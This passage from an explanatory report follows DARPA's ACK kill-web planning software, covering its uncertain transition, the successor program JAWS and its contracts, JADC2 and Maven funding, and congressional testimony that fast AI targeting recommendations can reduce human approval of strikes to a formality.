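A completed transition needs an owner with a budget, security approval to run on working military networks (accreditation), and people who use the software outside a demonstration. DARPA had fairly specific transition plans for some programs related to ACK. It planned to give parts of RSPACE, its air-planning software, to an Air Force program of record, meaning one with its own approved place in the defense budget. It also planned to put STITCHES in an accredited cloud repository and add upgrades that the future owners required. For SHARE, which lets handheld devices exchange information at several security levels, DARPA named the team that develops the military's Tactical Assault Kit as a possible recipient. That team would maintain the software and get it accredited for approved devices.

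No record has come to light of DARPA handing ACK over to the Air Force, Navy, Army or a combatant command, one of the joint headquarters that run military operations. On its program page, DARPA calls the technology a potential "important enabler" for concepts that the services are pursuing, but does not name a service that would pay for it. The Air Force was the most likely to adopt ACK because it had used the technology in its 2020 demonstration.

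DARPA's staff got ACK partway to accreditation by obtaining approval to run it on a secure network for that demonstration. That approval covered a week's trial, not daily use, and a later version on another headquarters' network would normally need its own review.

The only user DARPA has described is the air commander in the same demonstration, who worked through a scripted attack. There is no public account of a unit using ACK in its ordinary work.

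DARPA has not published an end date either. The last dated event is the Phase 2 award to BAE Systems, which Seapower reported on 31 August 2021. In April 2026, DARPA's program page still had the phrase "if the program is successful" and described the bid and offer language as under investigation. A $6.5 million contract is unlikely to have kept a team busy for more than four years, so the page is probably out of date. The page would look the same whether DARPA had shelved ACK or moved it into a classified system.

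STITCHES's later progress is better documented than ACK's. In April 2021, DARPA's deputy director praised both tools to a Senate subcommittee. A year later the agency's director, Tompkins (2022), told senators in *Accelerating Innovation for the Warfighter* that the Pentagon had evaluated STITCHES and found that it enabled systems to work together for JADC2. Her passage on Mosaic Warfare does not mention ACK. The omission proves little, since she was choosing examples, but ACK lacks comparable evidence from an outside evaluation.

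ACK may also have been harder to hand over because its natural buyer and its natural user were different organizations. Hoehn (2022) explains in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control*, a report for Congress, that the services organize, train and equip forces, while the combatant commands have the authority to employ them abroad. ACK is most useful when one service lends something to another. An Air Force budget officer would have been paying for software that sends Air Force fighters to solve an Army problem. STITCHES is easier to justify, since a service can use it to connect its own equipment. There was no obvious joint buyer either. When Hoehn wrote, JADC2 itself had no official program or budget request.

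### JAWS

Joint All-Domain Warfighting Software (JAWS) is the DARPA program that most resembles a successor to ACK. Like ACK, it was meant to help commanders assemble kill webs across domains, but at the scale of a theater, such as the western Pacific. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Home stretch eyed in project to develop large-scale military planning software* (2025), its intended users are joint force commanders, with some tactical units connecting to it when they need close coordination.

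A commander with two targets and a few aircraft nearby can assign aircraft to targets locally, but with 200 targets spread over an ocean, local commanders might fire three missiles at one ship and none at another, or use up the only jammer an hour before a bomber needs it. JAWS was meant to combine central and local planning, and to handle actions that must happen in order, such as a satellite pass, a jamming mission and a missile strike. It also had to keep working when some headquarters lost contact with others.

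DARPA hired Raytheon and Systems and Technology Research (STR), a Massachusetts firm. Shephard Media's *DARPA chases comprehensive battlespace awareness with JAWS* dates STR's first contract to December 2020. Defense Daily reports the increase that followed, and Shephard Media's *Raytheon continues JAWS work for DARPA to coordinate kill webs* covers Raytheon's share. HigherGov's contract record, *HR001123C0095*, collects Pentagon notices of STR's later work.

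| Date | Company | Work | Award | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | STR | Initial contract | $15.18 million | Not given |
| January 2021 | Raytheon | Initial contract | $10.45 million | April 2022 |
| Early 2022 | STR | Phases 1 and 2 | $15.05 million more, for a total of $30.22 million | June 2023 |
| July 2022 | Raytheon | Phase 2 | $18.58 million more, for a total of $29.03 million | October 2023 |
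| May 2023 | STR | Phase 3, new contract | $27.88 million | August 2024 |
| January 2025 | STR | Phase 4 | $9.66 million more, for a total of $44.03 million on the new contract | January 2026 |

The 2023 dates therefore mark the end of only the early phases of JAWS. Only STR appears in the notices for Phases 3 and 4, and it received the Phase 3 contract without competition. HigherGov lists that contract's end date as 30 September 2026, which is later than the Pentagon's date, with a possible extension to September 2028.

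The three contracts have a combined face value of about $103 million, nearly 16 times that of the one ACK award with a published price. This comparison is at best a rough guide to DARPA's priorities, because the price of BAE Systems' first ACK contract is unknown and the government does not always spend a contract's full value. DARPA was still funding JAWS in January 2025, and the program had no documented service owner yet.

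DARPA planned to test JAWS in a "live, virtual, constructive" environment, which mixes real forces, people in simulators and computer-generated units. Testers can run a scenario many times in such an environment and change one thing at a time, which they cannot do in a week of live firing. DARPA planned to use only four rack-mounted servers and five desktop workstations. No results from these tests are public.

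It is unclear whether JAWS inherited anything from ACK. The two programs have overlapping aims and share some technical questions, including how far ahead to plan and how to describe very different units in a common form. But the published descriptions of JAWS do not mention a Capability Marketplace, Virtual Liaison, bids or offers, and the programs have no known contractor in common.

The dates also suggest that JAWS did not simply succeed ACK. STR began work on JAWS eight months before BAE Systems received its Phase 2 contract for ACK, so DARPA was funding both at once. The JAWS Phase 3 notice describes the work as a continuation of STR's own research in Phases 1 and 2, and the Phase 4 notice cites the three earlier phases as its basis. Neither notice mentions ACK, although contract notices rarely record where ideas came from. Engineers or program managers may have carried lessons from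 one program to the other, but no document shows that JAWS took over ACK's software or staff.

### What commanders got instead

The Pentagon's wider effort was somewhat disorganized while ACK was running. The defense secretary signed a JADC2 implementation strategy on 13 May 2021, but *Battle Networks and the Future Force*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes "overlapping and sometimes contradictory efforts" under it. The Air Force had ABMS, the Army had Project Convergence and the Navy had Project Overmatch.

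Officials explained JADC2 by comparing it to Uber, whose software matches riders with drivers by distance, travel time and number of passengers. JADC2 would similarly match a target with the best weapon, which is close to what ACK was meant to do. Hoehn reports that skeptics asked who would have the authority to make such a match across domains. The question doesn't arise for Uber because its drivers are not already assigned to other tasks, as a weapon guarding an aircraft carrier would be. This question of authority is the second of ACK's three obstacles, and it was still unresolved in 2022.

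In February 2024 the Pentagon announced a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2, the name it adopted after adding allies to the plan. *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say* (Demarest, 2024) reports that this basic version tied together existing applications and data feeds, and that combatant commands were already using it, though officials did not disclose exactly where. Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who led the experiments behind it, said the department had delivered it six months after the deputy defense secretary asked for it. He stressed the value of combined data, "AI aside". Better shared data helps with ACK's first obstacle, the lack of information about what other domains have available, but it does not determine whose mission should give way.

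HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities* lists a request of $222.9 million for fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested more than $2 billion for command-and-control licenses and engineering support for the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the National Guard Bureau, according to a news digest, PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The request included over $1.5 billion to widen access to the Maven Smart System, a commercial product from the software company Palantir.

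That request largely closes the gap between buyer and user, because it funds software for the headquarters that will use it. Maven was getting the budget and users that ACK is not known to have had. Nothing public suggests that Maven contains ACK's software.

Newer tools also use a different kind of AI, called agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps toward a goal with little supervision. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) reported on one such tool in June 2026, along with continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents. ACK started with an effect that a commander already wanted and looked for someone to provide it. A tool that suggests targets enters the process earlier, where a mistake is worse because choosing a weapon efficiently doesn't help if the target is wrong. There is no evidence that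 this tool descends from ACK.

### When approval becomes a formality

If software can produce options within seconds, the person approving them may become the slowest part of the kill chain and come under pressure to hurry. Witnesses raised this objection with members of Congress at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

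Mysyshyn said that AI had compressed decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. A person supervising several systems may not spot a wrong recommendation in time, and often lacks the information or the ability to challenge it. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that this speed makes it hard to determine whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike. Both objections apply even if the weapon does not choose its own target, since the person formally responsible for each decision may still have little influence over it.

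The Pentagon bases its case for speed on the threat from adversaries. Under joint doctrine, commanders plan air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead, but according to Hoehn, defense officials argue that future wars may require decisions in hours, minutes or even seconds. China is building a comparable network, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. The argument is strong for a base under missile attack, because even a careful decision is useless if it comes after the missile hits.

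Software can also give a commander more time to think. Suppose a missile is four minutes away and staff need three minutes to find out which units are free, leaving the commander one minute to judge the options. If software does the search in ten seconds, the commander has almost four minutes. The benefit disappears if the headquarters uses the software to take on more decisions. An officer whose workload rises from 20 recommendations an hour to 120 has 30 seconds to review each one instead of three minutes. Much of the dispute is about whether a headquarters will use the software to spend longer on each decision or to make more of them, and in a large war it will be under pressure to make more.

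US policy leaves that choice largely open. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, which Oliverio describes as the governing rule in September 2026, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording sets no minimum time for review. It also applies to weapons, and a planning tool that recommends a weapon may not count as one. The department's 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military workflows around current AI. The directive and the strategy do not formally conflict, but the strategy adds to the pressure that worried the witnesses.

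ACK is open to the objection even though a person made the choice. In the 2020 demonstration, the commander could refuse the recommended play but could not have searched the software's thousands of options for a better one. The case for speed was about as strong as it can be because the target was an incoming cruise missile, but the same list would deserve much more suspicion if the target were a building.

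The marketplace also puts at risk the judgment of the officer who lends a unit. If a squadron commander must agree in advance to lend two fighters, the commander might not be asked again when the request comes, even if the situation has changed. The witnesses were concerned with the person who approves a strike, but in ACK the lender's decision could become a formality before the approver's does.

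ACK does better on the questions that Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, raised at the hearing. He wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. He said that small changes in the inputs to statistical AI can produce very different outputs.

An optimizer can do that too. In the earlier example with two requests, the best plan sends the fighters to B if their supplier states a cost of 41, but leaves B undefended if the cost is 43. But an investigator with the stated values, costs and probabilities could repeat the calculation and find the reason, which is much harder with a large machine-learning model. This works only if the software keeps those records, and DARPA has not said whether ACK does. Suppliers' secrecy would also complicate the audit, because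 the cost of 43 might reflect a classified mission, and the investigator would need clearance to learn whether it was justified.
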